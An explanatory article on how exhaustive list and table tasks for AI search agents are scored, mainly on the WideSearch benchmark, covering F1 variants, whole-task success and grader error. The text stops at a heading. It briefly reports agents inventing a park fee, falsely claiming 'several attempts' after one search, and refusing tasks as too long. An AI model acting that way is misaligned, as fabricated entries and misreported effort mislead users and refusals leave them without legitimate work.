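# Whole-task success and item-level recall in scoring exhaustive list and table tasks

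## What an exhaustive collection task is and how it is scored

An exhaustive collection task asks for every item that meets a description, often with several facts about each one. For example, a financial analyst might want all the companies in a sector that pass certain revenue and growth thresholds, or a job seeker might want every vacancy for a given role, place and level of experience. Most people could do either task with a search engine and enough patience, so they would like to give the work to an AI agent. An AI agent here is a language model that can run web searches, read the results and decide what to look up next.

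*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers, made up of 200 exhaustive collection tasks. It distinguishes these from two other kinds of work that search agents do. One is finding a single well-hidden fact, which is hard to locate but gives a grader only one short answer to check. The other is writing a research report, which requires selection and judgment, and which graders have to assess subjectively. In an exhaustive collection task, each fact is fairly easy to find, but there may be thousands of them, and a grader can check them one by one.

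Every such task requires the agent to establish a set and then fill in facts about each member. Wong and colleagues give the example of a student who wants the minimum grade average for master's programmes in civil engineering at the Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight, sixteen universities in all. Establishing this set is trivial because both groups are short, closed lists, so nearly all the work is in finding the facts. The job seeker's set is harder to establish because nobody publishes a complete list of vacancies to check against. Overlooking a member is also a bigger mistake than misreading a phone number, because the agent loses every fact about that member instead of just one.

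### Cells, rows and the answer key

Most of these benchmarks ask for a table. A *cell* is one fact in it, such as one clinic's phone number. A *row* contains one member of the set and all the facts requested about it. A grader compares the agent's table with a reference table, called the *answer key*. If a task asks for a plain list, each answer counts as a cell.

The scoring program first matches submitted rows to rows of the answer key. For each WideSearch task, the annotators chose one or more columns that identify a row, such as the date in a list of concerts. The program pairs rows using those columns, then compares them cell by cell. EvalScope's *WideSearch*, a public re-implementation of the scorer, lists the types of comparison: exact matching for some text, looser matching for numbers, dates and web links, and a second language model as judge where the wording can vary. The judge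 also checks whether two differently written names refer to the same thing.

A cell therefore counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's own comparison rule, and these rules differ. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) describes a Korean benchmark of the same kind that allows numbers to be off by 5% and accepts a bare year where the answer key has a full date in that year. In WideSearch, an answer that the scoring program cannot read as a table, or one with the wrong columns, scores zero whatever facts it contains.

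With the comparisons done, three counts are enough. Let *C* be the number of correct cells, *S* the number of cells the agent submitted, and *K* the number of cells in the answer key. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{S}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{K}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2C}{S + K}$$

Precision is the share of the agent's submitted items that are correct. Recall is the share of the answer key that the agent found. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. All three measures come from research on search engines. Stanford NLP's textbook page *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* explains why F1 doesn't use an ordinary average. A search engine that returns every document it holds has a recall of 100%, so an ordinary average would give it at least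 50% even though it filtered nothing out. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the harmonic mean gives it 0.02%.

The same formula yields different scores depending on what is counted. Counting cells gives *item-level F1*, and counting rows gives *row-level F1*, where a row is correct only if every cell in it is right. *A-MapReduce* (2026) writes out both versions for WideSearch tables. Counting only which members the agent found, and ignoring the facts about them, gives *membership F1*. *Ko-WideSearch* calls this "Item-F1", whereas in WideSearch an item is a cell, so two papers can use nearly the same label for different measurements.

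All of these give *partial credit*: the score rises with each correct item. *Whole-task success* is all-or-nothing. A task scores 1 if the agent's table matches the key with nothing missing, extra or wrong, and 0 otherwise. Over a benchmark,

$$\text{whole-task success rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with a perfect table}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

*Ko-WideSearch* defines success as a row-level F1 of exactly 1. This is the same condition, because 2*C*/(*S* + *K*) equals 1 only when every submitted row is correct and no row of the key is missing.

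### Six clinics near Fresno

*WideSearch* (2026), a page of test results from OpenRouter, which sells access to many firms' AI models, includes one run small enough to score by hand. The task, from the WideSearch benchmark, was to list the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of a street in Fresno, California, leaving out any that closed during the year. For each clinic, the agent had to give the name, county, full address, phone number and Saturday hours. The answer key has six rows and five columns, or 30 cells. OpenRouter allowed the agent one turn of searching and showed it only excerpts from the search results.

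The agent returned three clinics, all with addresses in the city of Fresno, and missed three named after other places (Madera, Merced and Tulare). Of the 15 cells it submitted, 14 were right. The wrong one was the Saturday hours for Planned Parenthood's Family First clinic, where the agent gave the same hours as for the Fulton Street clinic. According to the key, only Fulton Street opens on Saturdays.

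| What one counts | Correct | Submitted | In the key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (item level) | 14 | 15 | 30 | 14/15 = 93.3% | 14/30 = 46.7% | 28/45 = 62.2% |
| Rows (row level) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2/3 = 66.7% | 2/6 = 33.3% | 4/9 = 44.4% |
| Members | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3/3 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% | 6/9 = 66.7% |

Whole-task success is 0. It would also be 0 if the agent had found all six clinics and made only the one mistake about Saturday hours. That table would have had 29 of 30 cells right, with an item-level F1 of 96.7% and a row-level F1 of 83.3%.

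The agent had to find the clinics and fill in facts about each one. It filled in the facts well, getting 11 of 12 right for the clinics it found, not counting their names. It did badly at finding clinics, and the three it missed account for 15 of the 16 cells that lowered its recall.

### The same F1 for a short table and a padded one

The 62.2% figure shows none of that. OpenRouter labels it "answer-item accuracy", which a reader could easily take to mean that 62.2% of the cells were right, but the figure is not a share of any set of cells. The agent got 93.3% of the cells it returned right and delivered 46.7% of the cells the task called for.

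A little algebra shows what F1 leaves out. Write *W* for the submitted cells that are not correct and *M* for the cells of the key that the agent failed to deliver. Then *S* = *C* + *W* and *K* = *C* + *M*, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + W + M}$$

The two kinds of error enter F1 only as a sum. In the Fresno run *W* is 1 and *M* is 16, and any other split of those 17 errors, with the same 14 correct cells, would give the same score. (The wrong cell counts in both *W* and *M*, as a false entry and as a missing true value, so *M* is 16 although the missing clinics account for only 15.) Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, work from this form of the equation and suggest converting F1 into a plain share, *C*/(*C* + *W* + *M*), which is 14/31, or 45%, for Fresno. This share is easier to put into words, but it rises and falls exactly as F1 does and also doesn't show how the errors divide between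 *W* and *M*.

Suppose a second agent had returned twelve clinics. Six were the right ones, with one wrong cell in each of two rows, and the other six had closed or were too far away. Of the 60 cells submitted, 28 would be correct. Precision would be 46.7% and recall 93.3%, which swaps the real run's two figures, so item-level F1 would still be 62.2%. Row-level F1 and membership F1 would also stay the same, at 44.4% and 66.7%. Yet the two tables leave their users with different work. The first user has an accurate half of the list, but can't tell from the table that the other half is missing. The second has almost all the correct data and needs to remove six clinics.

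A third agent might have found exactly the six right clinics but filled in 11 of the 30 cells wrongly, for an item-level F1 of 63.3%. Its membership F1 of 100% would distinguish that table from the others, but the user would still have to check every entry.

Which kind of error matters more depends on the user. Stanford NLP contrasts ordinary web surfers, who want relevant results on the first page and don't need to see everything, with paralegals and intelligence analysts, who will read through a good deal of irrelevant material to avoid missing something. Weighted versions of the F measure can give recall more weight for the second group. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it helps a great deal when researchers also report the two separately. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), which describes a team of cooperating search agents, reports an item-level precision of 83.9%, a recall of 79.7% and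 an F1 of 80.3% on WideSearch. Recall is lower than precision, which means the tables tended to contain too few items.

### Averaging over tasks and attempts

Benchmarks usually compute F1 for each task and then take the plain mean. Stanford NLP calls the general method macroaveraging. It gives every task equal weight, so a six-row table counts as much as one with 500 rows. Microaveraging instead pools all the individual decisions before computing the score.

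The difference can be large. Take the Fresno run together with an imaginary task of 500 rows and five columns, on which an agent returns every row and gets 2,250 of the 2,500 cells right, for an item-level F1 of 90%. Averaging the two tasks' F1 scores gives 76.1%, while pooling their cells gives 89.8%. With averaging, the Fresno task lowers the score by almost 14 points, though its key has only 30 cells. Task sizes vary just as much in real benchmarks. Wong and colleagues count 939 cells in the average English answer key and 2,001 in the average Chinese one, with nine tasks above 5,000 cells and only two at 100 or fewer, so the clinic table is unusually small.

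The plain mean is a reasonable choice for someone who hands over one task at a time and wants to know how the next is likely to go. But a mean item-level F1 of 80% does not imply that 80% of the cells in the benchmark were right, and readers cannot calculate it from the mean precision and mean recall reported with it. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) gives this warning about its own scores. In WideSearch, OpenAI's o3, working as a single agent, had a mean item-level precision of 62.8% and a mean recall of 49.8%. The harmonic mean of those two is 55.5%, but the reported F1 is 52.6%.

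The discrepancy comes from the order of averaging, not from an error. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compared the two calculations for classifiers, and the same algebra applies to tasks. The mean of the separate F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the means, and it is lower when the ratio of precision to recall varies. The balance between missing and wrong entries in o3's answers must therefore have differed from table to table.

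An agent given the same task twice will often produce two different tables, so Wong and colleagues ran each task four times. They report the mean score over the four attempts as "Avg@4". They also report a *best of N*, the highest score among N attempts at the same task. They call it "Max@4" for F1 and "Pass@4" for whole-task success, where a task passes if any one of the four tables is perfect. Picking the best attempt requires the answer key, which a user with a real task does not have, so that user would need some other way to choose among the four tables.

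## WideSearch in 2025: most cells right, almost no complete tables

Wong and colleagues in the AI research group at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released WideSearch on 11 August 2025. Its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, cover 18 topics. The team started from real users' questions in fields such as finance, education and healthcare, and rewrote the vague ones until each had an answer that a grader could check. They kept only questions whose answers don't change over time and can be found by anyone with a search engine.

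For each question, an annotator searched the web exhaustively and compiled a reference answer. The team discarded a question if any of several strong language models could answer it completely from memory, or if the annotator had needed less than 10 minutes or fewer than 10 web pages to answer it. Finally, they collected a commercial agent's answer to each remaining question and had both the scoring program and human experts grade it. If the two sets of scores were less than 95% similar, they revised the task and its answer key and repeated the check.

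A few very large tables pull up the average size (939 cells in English and 2,001 in Chinese), but 136 of the 200 answer keys have between 100 and 1,000 cells. To measure how much work the tasks take a person, Wong and colleagues had 30 people do 100 of them, with two people working separately on each. Counting only the more accurate person in each pair, a task took 2.3 hours on average and required 44 web pages.

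### Grading a list of 533 concerts

One of the tasks asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, the concert's name, the country, the city and the venue. The answer key has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. Each row is identified by its date, so a language model first matches the submitted dates to those in the key. Some other tasks need a combination of columns to identify a row. In a table of the top five universities in each of five subjects, the same university can appear under several subjects.

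Concert names and countries must then match the key exactly, apart from small differences in formatting. For cities and venues, a judge model (GPT-4.1 by default) accepts any wording that refers to the same place. A submitted row with no match in the key counts as extra, and a row in the key with no match in the submission counts as missing. An agent that makes a mistake in an identifying column, such as a wrong date, therefore usually loses credit for the city and venue as well, even if both are right, and the real concert counts as missing.

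Wong and colleagues tested the scoring program on 200 answers, one for each task, and found that it agreed with human experts on 98.0% of its judgments. That is good enough for item-level F1 but less reassuring for whole-task success, because 2% of an average English table is about 19 cells, and one wrongly rejected cell fails a perfect table. The disagreements may cluster in a few awkward columns and so affect few tasks, but we can't tell from the overall agreement rate. Paper Notes, a website that summarizes research papers, gives an example of a wrong rejection in which the judge marked down "Carlosslimhelu family" for a small difference in wording that people considered equivalent.

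The data may contain mistakes too. RLinf's *WideSeek-R1 Evaluation*, the documentation for testing a later search agent, recommends a reformatted copy of WideSearch that "includes several data fixes", but doesn't list them. If any of those fixes corrected an answer key, an agent with an entirely correct table would have failed the original version of that task.

### Thirty-six perfect tables in 800 attempts

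Wong and colleagues tested three kinds of system. A *single agent* was one language model with a search tool and a tool for reading web pages. In the *multi-agent* setup, a main agent could split the task among other agents, which searched in parallel. The third kind was commercial AI assistants in their ordinary web-browsing modes. The team deliberately kept the instructions for the first two kinds plain. For example, they didn't require a single agent to check its work, and they didn't tell a main agent how finely to divide a task. A more careful setup might therefore have scored higher with the same models.

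These are some of the August 2025 results, averaged over four attempts at each task. The last row comes from a separate trial with people.

| System | Whole-task success rate | Row-level F1 | Item-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, single agent | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, single agent | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, single agent | 1.1% | 29.7% | 54.4% |
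| DeepSeek-R1, single agent | 0.4% | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| o3, multi-agent | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, multi-agent | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2, multi-agent | 3.0% | 36.2% | 61.2% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial assistant | 4.3% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
| One person working alone (20 tasks) | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

With four attempts at each of 200 tasks, o3's success rates amount to 36 perfect tables in 800 attempts as a single agent and 41 in the multi-agent setup. That difference is too small to show that one setup is better. The seven models that Wong and colleagues tested as single agents produced 107 perfect tables in 5,600 attempts, 83 of them in English. The English tables are on average less than half the size of the Chinese ones, which probably explains some of the gap between the languages, though the websites and the quality of the search results also differ.

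The two F1 scores and the success rate don't always rank systems in the same order. As a single agent, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher item-level F1 than o3, by about five points, but produced half as many perfect tables (18 against 36). o3 had the higher row-level F1, which suggests that its correct cells were more often together in the same row, and sometimes in the same table.

All seven models scored 3 to 7 points higher on item-level F1 in the multi-agent setup. Wong and colleagues credit the division of labour, but the multi-agent teams also searched much more. With Claude Sonnet 4, searches per task rose from about 8 to 28 and pages opened from 3 to 12. A single agent that searched that much might also have improved, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

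All these agents opened fewer pages than people did. The single agents opened between one and six pages per task on average, and the most active team, which used o3, opened 16, while the people in the timing study consulted 44. The comparison is a little unfair because the search tool also gave agents summaries of pages they hadn't opened. Still, an agent probably couldn't reliably fill a table of a thousand cells from two or three pages unless one of them contained the whole list.

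The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and the conference abstract gives the best success rate as 7% instead of 5%. The abstract doesn't name the system, but according to Paper Notes it was OpenAI's GPT-5 in the multi-agent setup, which scored 7.3%, while GPT-5 as a single agent scored 6.9%. At 800 attempts each, that would be 58 perfect tables against 55. The single agent solved more tasks at least once in four attempts, 13.5% against 12.0%. So the increase from 5% to 7% came from testing a newer model, and using several agents instead of one made almost no difference to it. Success rates rose much further in 2026, when *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) reported 38.5%.

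### How well people do

To see how well one person would do, Wong and colleagues picked 10 English and 10 Chinese tasks at random and gave two to each of 10 people. Participants could use any tool, including AI assistants, and had no time limit; they stopped when they were confident that their answer was complete. Only four of the 20 tables matched the answer key exactly.

With only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the 20% success rate runs from about 6% to 44%, and the bottom of that range is close to what o3 achieved. The agents also faced all 200 tasks, and the 20 in the human trial may have been easier or harder than average. The partial-credit scores are better evidence that people outperformed the agents, since their item-level F1 of 82.4% was 20 points above that of the best system in the August 2025 results. But people working alone still had a milder form of the agents'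 problem, because most of their tables were not fully correct even though most of their cells were.

Wong and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their abstract, where they write that several people checking one another's work can reach a success rate near 100%, given enough time. They repeat the claim in the 2026 abstract but don't report a trial in which anyone did this. The closest thing in the paper is their account of making the answer keys, which they say took multiple annotators several rounds of searching, revising and cross-checking. That can't test the claim, because a group's final table matches the answer key by definition if it becomes the key.

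A test of the figure near 100% would have a second group build tables for the same tasks without seeing the keys, then count how many matched the keys. The group would probably do much better than 20%, because a mistake would survive only if everyone overlooked it. It might still fall well short of 100%, particularly if the keys contain mistakes or if two careful groups can disagree about what belongs in a table. The team measured human success only for people working alone, who scored 20%, so the figure near 100% is an untested claim.

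### What 128 attempts could and couldn't do

Wong and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts help an agent that rarely completes a table on its first try. They gave Kimi K2, running as a single agent, up to 128 attempts at each task. They recorded the best item-level F1 among the attempts and whether any attempt produced a perfect table.

The average item-level score rose from 54.4% for one attempt to 65.1% for the best of four and close to 80% for the best of 128. The share of tasks with at least one perfect table rose from 1.1% with one attempt to 3.5% with four, and was still below 20% with 128.

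Wong and colleagues conclude that finding any one fact is not especially difficult, and that the hard part is getting every fact right in the same table. The experiment supports the second point better than the first, because best-of-N is the score of a single table. If Kimi K2 found a concert on its 17th attempt but missed it on its best one, that concert adds nothing to the score. Combining all 128 tables and counting how much of the answer key appeared in at least one of them would better show which facts the agent could find. That count would almost certainly be higher than the recall of the best single table, but the paper doesn't include it.

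The number of solved tasks is surprisingly low in view of how many chances the agent had. Suppose that each attempt at any task had the same 1.1% chance of producing a perfect table, independently of the other attempts. The chance of at least one perfect table in 128 attempts would then be

$$1 - (1 - 0.011)^{128} \approx 0.76$$

so Kimi K2 should have solved about three-quarters of the tasks. It solved fewer than a fifth. Its perfect tables must therefore have come mostly from a small group of tasks that it could sometimes complete, while on more than 80% of the tasks it failed 128 times in a row.

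Agents may fail this consistently for several reasons, and more attempts of the same kind would help little with any of them. Some tables may be so long that the agent is nearly certain to make at least one error every time. In other tasks, the agent may repeat the same mistake, such as never looking for a source it needs. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case no number of attempts will help.

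They are also of limited use to someone without the answer key. A table picked at random from the 128 scores 54.4% on average, the same as a single attempt. Keeping the entries that most of the tables agree on might do better, but Wong and colleagues didn't try that.

### Missing entries and wrong ones

In every system that Wong and colleagues tested, average item-level recall was lower than average precision. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-R1 as a single agent, with a precision of 57.3% and a recall of 37.2%. It was narrowest for the team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents, with a precision of 68.6% and a recall of 60.5%. The multi-agent setup narrowed the gap for all seven models, mainly by raising recall, perhaps because the extra searching found more of the missing entries.

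The same pattern appears with other models. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reports WideSearch scores for three language models, each in three setups, and item-level precision was higher than recall in all nine cases. The highest-scoring setup had 72.4% precision and 63.4% recall.

Wong and colleagues call inadequate recall the primary bottleneck. Low recall was a serious problem, but precision was also poor. For o3 as a single agent, cell-level precision averaged 62.8%, so more than a third of the submitted cells in a typical table didn't match the key. Row-level precision was 40.1%, so most submitted rows contained at least one mistake. If o3 had kept adding rows of the same quality until its tables were the right length, recall would have risen to match precision, but hardly any tables would still have been perfect.

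The team also read through the agents' work to see what went wrong, and they describe four kinds of failure, each with an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro working as a single agent. They don't count how often each kind occurred, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the low scores.

Incomplete planning was one cause of missing entries. In one task, the agent had to list the top five universities in each of five subject areas, with their positions in several rankings, websites, application deadlines and fees. It ran six searches, all about the subject rankings, and never searched for the other information. If the table has 25 rows, the five columns it didn't research contain 125 of the 200 cells. Such an omission lowers row-level F1 even more than item-level F1, because one missing column makes every row incomplete.

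In another task, the agent gave up too early. It had to find World Bank figures for each sub-Saharan African country's annual GDP growth from 2022 to 2024. It ran one broad search and opened one page, which had figures for the region as a whole. It could easily have searched next for individual countries or the World Bank's own database, but it replied that it had been unable to find the data "after several attempts".

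The other two examples led to wrong entries. In one, the agent looked up the minimum grade average for Harvard's master's programme in civil engineering and entered 3.0 out of 4.0, which it had found on a University of Houston page. The search was sensible and the agent copied the number correctly, but it didn't check which university the page belonged to.

In the last example, the agent invented a fact. The task asked for entrance fees at US national parks in June 2025, and a search for them returned nothing. The agent entered $15 for Everglades National Park when it should have marked the fee as unavailable. This kind of mistake is especially awkward for users because a made-up price looks the same as a real one, whereas an empty cell shows where more work is needed.

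Some attempts failed for reasons that had little to do with finding or reading information. Agents left out details that a tool required, or tried to use tools that didn't exist. Some looped until they exceeded the amount of text the model could handle. Others refused the task, asking the user to narrow the question or objecting that the answer would be too long. An attempt without a readable table scores zero, so these failures lower the average F1 scores as well as the success rate.

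Wong and colleagues had meant to include in their tests the "deep research" modes of commercial assistants, which spend longer on a question than an ordinary search does. But these modes often returned a long report with several tables when the task called for one, which made automatic grading difficult, so the team tested the assistants' ordinary browsing modes instead.

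## How small error rates add up, worked on a 533-row table

Part of the gap between item-level F1 and whole-task success is simple arithmetic. The Taylor Swift task has 533 rows and five columns, so an agent has to get 2,665 cells right to complete it. Suppose it gets each cell right with probability *p*, and a mistake in one cell makes mistakes in the others neither more nor less likely. If we ignore the possibility of extra rows, the chance of a perfect table with *n* cells is

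$$P(\text{perfect table}) = p^n$$

At 99.9% accuracy per cell, the agent makes an average of 2.7 mistakes in the concert table and has a 7% chance of making none. The table below compares this task with the six-row clinic table from Fresno (30 cells) and an English WideSearch table of average size (939 cells).

| Accuracy per cell | Average number of wrong cells, concerts | Chance of a perfect table, 30 cells | 939 cells | 2,665 cells (concerts) |
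|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 133 | 21.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 27 | 74.0% | 0.008% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 2.7 | 97.0% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| 99.974% | 0.7 | 99.2% | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| 99.99% | 0.3 | 99.7% | 91.0% | 76.6% |

A 50% chance of a perfect concert table requires an error rate of about one in 3,800 cells, and a 90% chance requires about one in 25,000. When accuracy is already this high, small improvements greatly increase the success rate but hardly affect partial credit. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy adds less than a tenth of a point to item-level F1 but raises the chance of success from 7% to 77%. At lower accuracies, an agent could improve from 50% to 95% and still complete almost no tables of this size.

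*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to tasks of different lengths. Ord assumes that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. Doubling the number of cells also squares it, so an agent with a 7% chance of completing a list of 533 concerts would have a 0.5% chance with 1,066. Ord suggests using the model as a baseline and looking for departures from it, and there are some large departures in WideSearch.

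### People did far better than the formula predicts

People working alone on WideSearch tasks had an average item-level F1 of 82.4%, and they got four of the 20 tables in the human trial exactly right. That is far more than we would predict using 82.4% as *p*, which makes the chance of a perfect concert table about 1 in 10<sup>224</sup>. The 20 tables varied in size, but even a 30-cell table would be perfect only 0.3% of the time. F1 isn't exactly the share of cells that were right, but this matters little, because any accuracy below 99% predicts almost no perfect tables of average size.

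The formula also predicts too little variation in scores. If people had an independent 82.4% chance of getting each cell right, nearly every table as long as the concert list would score between 81% and 84%, and a perfect score would be far outside that range.

Because the 82.4% is a plain average over tables, we can work out how the imperfect ones did:

$$0.20 \times 100\% + 0.80 \times 78\% = 82.4\%$$

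So the 16 imperfect tables had an average item-level F1 of 78%, and the same subtraction gives an average row-level F1 of 61.5%. This calculation makes no assumption about whether errors are independent. It shows that errors were concentrated in some tables and absent from others, which the overall average of 82.4% doesn't reveal.

The same calculation helps compare agents. OpenRouter tested several models on WideSearch in 2026 with the same search engine and a limit of 25 search turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an item-level F1 of 84.0% and completed 21 of 100 tables perfectly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an F1 of 68.2% but completed 20.2% of tables perfectly. Without the perfect tables, their average F1 scores are 79.7% and 60.2%. The difference in F1 therefore came almost entirely from the tables they failed, some of which may have scored zero because they were empty or unreadable.

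Another measure of the clustering is the number of independent cells that would produce the human results. That number is about eight, because 0.824<sup>8</sup> is 21%. People correctly completed tables with hundreds or thousands of cells about as often as if each table had eight independent pieces, each entirely right or entirely wrong. Real tables don't divide so neatly, and a mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same figure, but it gives a rough sense of how far the results are from what 2,665 independent cells would produce.

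### How one mistake spoils many cells

Errors cluster partly because many cells depend on the same step. An agent will probably copy dates, cities and venues from pages that list many shows, rather than look up 2,665 concert facts one at a time. If it misses a page that lists 100 concerts, it loses 500 cells, but if it finds the page and copies it carefully, all 500 are likely to be right.

A misunderstanding can also make a whole column wrong. The concert task requires names to match the answer key, which has "Fearless Tour" without an article and "The Eras Tour" with one. An agent that put "The" in front of every name would probably have the name cell marked wrong for every Fearless concert, though most readers would accept the name. If it got every concert name wrong and everything else right, it would have 533 wrong cells, an item-level F1 of 80% and a row-level F1 of zero.

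Some tables depend heavily on finding one source. An agent filling in the table of African economies can copy almost everything from the World Bank's database, which has the growth figures, so finding that database matters far more than the accuracy of any individual cell. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at a page of regional totals and delivered no table.

An agent's early mistakes have more time to spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) used a language model to read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and identify where the error behind each failure first appeared. The median error appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Most of the runs involved answering questions rather than filling in tables, but an early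 mistake about which concerts to include could persist in the same way.

Shared causes like these can make perfect tables more common without raising average accuracy. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper about how well AI agents in a team understand what their teammates believe, illustrates this with two beliefs that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both beliefs are right 64% of the time, one is wrong 32% of the time, and both are wrong 4% of the time. If the two beliefs always go wrong together, that 32% splits evenly between the other two outcomes, so both are right 80% of the time and both are wrong 20% of the time.

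The same is true of larger tables if the errors have independent causes, such as missed pages, that can only make cells more likely to be wrong. The chance of a perfect table is then at least *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Dependence could also make perfect tables rarer than the formula predicts. For example, an agent with a limited number of searches might get the venues right only by neglecting the dates. The human results suggest that the first effect is much stronger, at least for people.

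*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for agents on long tasks, concludes the opposite in an appendix, that positively correlated errors make complete success less likely than independent errors would. The appendix is right that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But if the average number of errors stays the same, more variation generally means more runs with many errors and more with none. The two-belief example refutes the appendix's upper limit on the chance of complete success. For two beliefs that always go wrong together, the limit is 57%, but the true chance is 80%.

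### Easy tables and hard ones

Tasks also differ in difficulty, so one value of *p* can't describe a whole benchmark. If an agent has accuracy *p<sub>t</sub>* on task *t*, which has *n<sub>t</sub>* cells, and errors within each task are independent, its expected success rate over *T* tasks is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,n_t}$$

When all the tables have the same length *n*, the expected whole-task success rate is the average of *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. By Jensen's inequality, this is never lower than the average accuracy raised to the power *n*. The graph of *p*<sup>*n*</sup> curves upward, so above-average accuracy on one task adds more than an equal shortfall on another takes away.

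For example, suppose every table has 500 cells, and an agent gets 99.9% of cells right on half the tables and 97% on the other half. It will get every cell right in 61% of the easier tables and practically none of the harder ones, for an overall success rate of 30%. Its average accuracy is 98.45%, and raising that to the power 500 gives only 0.04%. The agent's poor accuracy on the harder tables barely lowers its overall success rate, because it would have failed nearly all of them even at 99%.

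*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the same inequality to repeated attempts at a task. When an agent's success rate varies across tasks, it is more likely to succeed on every attempt at a task, and less likely to succeed at least once, than if every task had the average success rate. The second effect explains why Kimi K2 solved so few WideSearch tasks even with 128 attempts at each.

Repeated runs on other kinds of tasks show something similar. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) analyses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

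Zhao also shows that an agent's risk of failure can appear to fall as a task goes on even when it is constant within every task, if some tasks are riskier than others. The long tasks that agents complete are then mostly those with a low risk. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk does fall during a task. One run per task isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Repeated runs can help, but their results may agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a fault in the computers that ran them all.

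Agents search more on the tables they get wrong, which is another sign that those tables are harder. Patel's OpenRouter article, *Live Web Search Benchmarks*, reports that agents with a 25-turn limit ran an average of 17.6 searches for the WideSearch tables they got right and 23.4 for those they got wrong. One agent ran 81 searches for a single table and still failed. So searching less than usual wasn't generally why agents failed.

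To see how much difficulty can matter, it helps to let the error rate vary continuously. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) does this for repeated attempts, using a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The algebra also works for tables if θ is a task's error rate per cell:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^n\right] = \frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

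Here α and β determine the shape of the distribution, *B* and Γ are the beta and gamma functions, and the approximation holds for large *n*. Because of the factor *n*<sup>−α</sup>, the chance of a perfect table falls only as a power of the table's length, rather than exponentially as it would with a fixed error rate.

With α = 0.22 and β = 1.03, average accuracy is 82.4% and a table of 1,000 cells is perfect 20% of the time, both matching the human trial. Doubling the table to 2,000 cells reduces the chance of a perfect table to 17%, whereas Ord's squaring rule would reduce it to 4%. Many other distributions would fit the two human figures, so people's error rates may not follow this one. But the example shows that length may matter little when most perfect tables come from tasks with very low error rates. This may help explain why longer tables weren't harder in *Ko-WideSearch*.

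### What 98% agreement implies about the grader

The grader's mistakes add up too, because a correct table passes only if the grader accepts every cell. The WideSearch scoring program agreed with human experts 98.0% of the time, and the choice of judge model hardly changed this. Wong and colleagues tried three other models and got rates between 97.8% and 98.3%. If the program rejected 2% of correct cells at random, a correct table of 939 cells would pass about once in 170 million attempts. But agents and people have passed far more often than that, so the disagreements can't be random rejections of this kind.

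A correct table might do better than this calculation suggests, for several reasons. Some of the disagreements may be wrong cells that the program accepted, which can only raise the success rate. The judge model also grades only some of the columns, which contain 1,066 of the concert table's 2,665 cells. It grades each column in one go, so its mistakes may cluster just as an agent's do. Finally, the agreement rate comes from commercial agents' answers, most of which probably contained many mistakes, so the rate for entirely correct tables could be quite different.

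We can therefore infer very little from the agreement rate about the highest success rate a flawless agent could reach. If the grader's mistakes were all in a few tables, only about 2% of tasks might be impossible to pass. If it wrongly rejected a few cells in every table, no task could be passed. If its only mistakes were to accept wrong cells, a flawless agent could score 100%. Actual results are more informative, since Web2BigTable's success rate of 38.5% means that at least that share of tasks can be passed, unless the grader accepted some tables it should have rejected.

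A more direct test would be to have people reword the entries in the answer keys without changing any facts, then count how many of the reworded tables pass. Researchers could also check by hand the tables that failed because of only one or two cells, since grading mistakes are most likely to have changed those results.

Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote may not help much, because a judge that gets an entry wrong once may well get it wrong again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared two statistical models of repeated judgments by language models. The one that treated repeated judgments of an item as independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings tested. The one that allowed for correlation did better, but still underestimated the error rate in 26 of the 42.

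### Errors in the answer key

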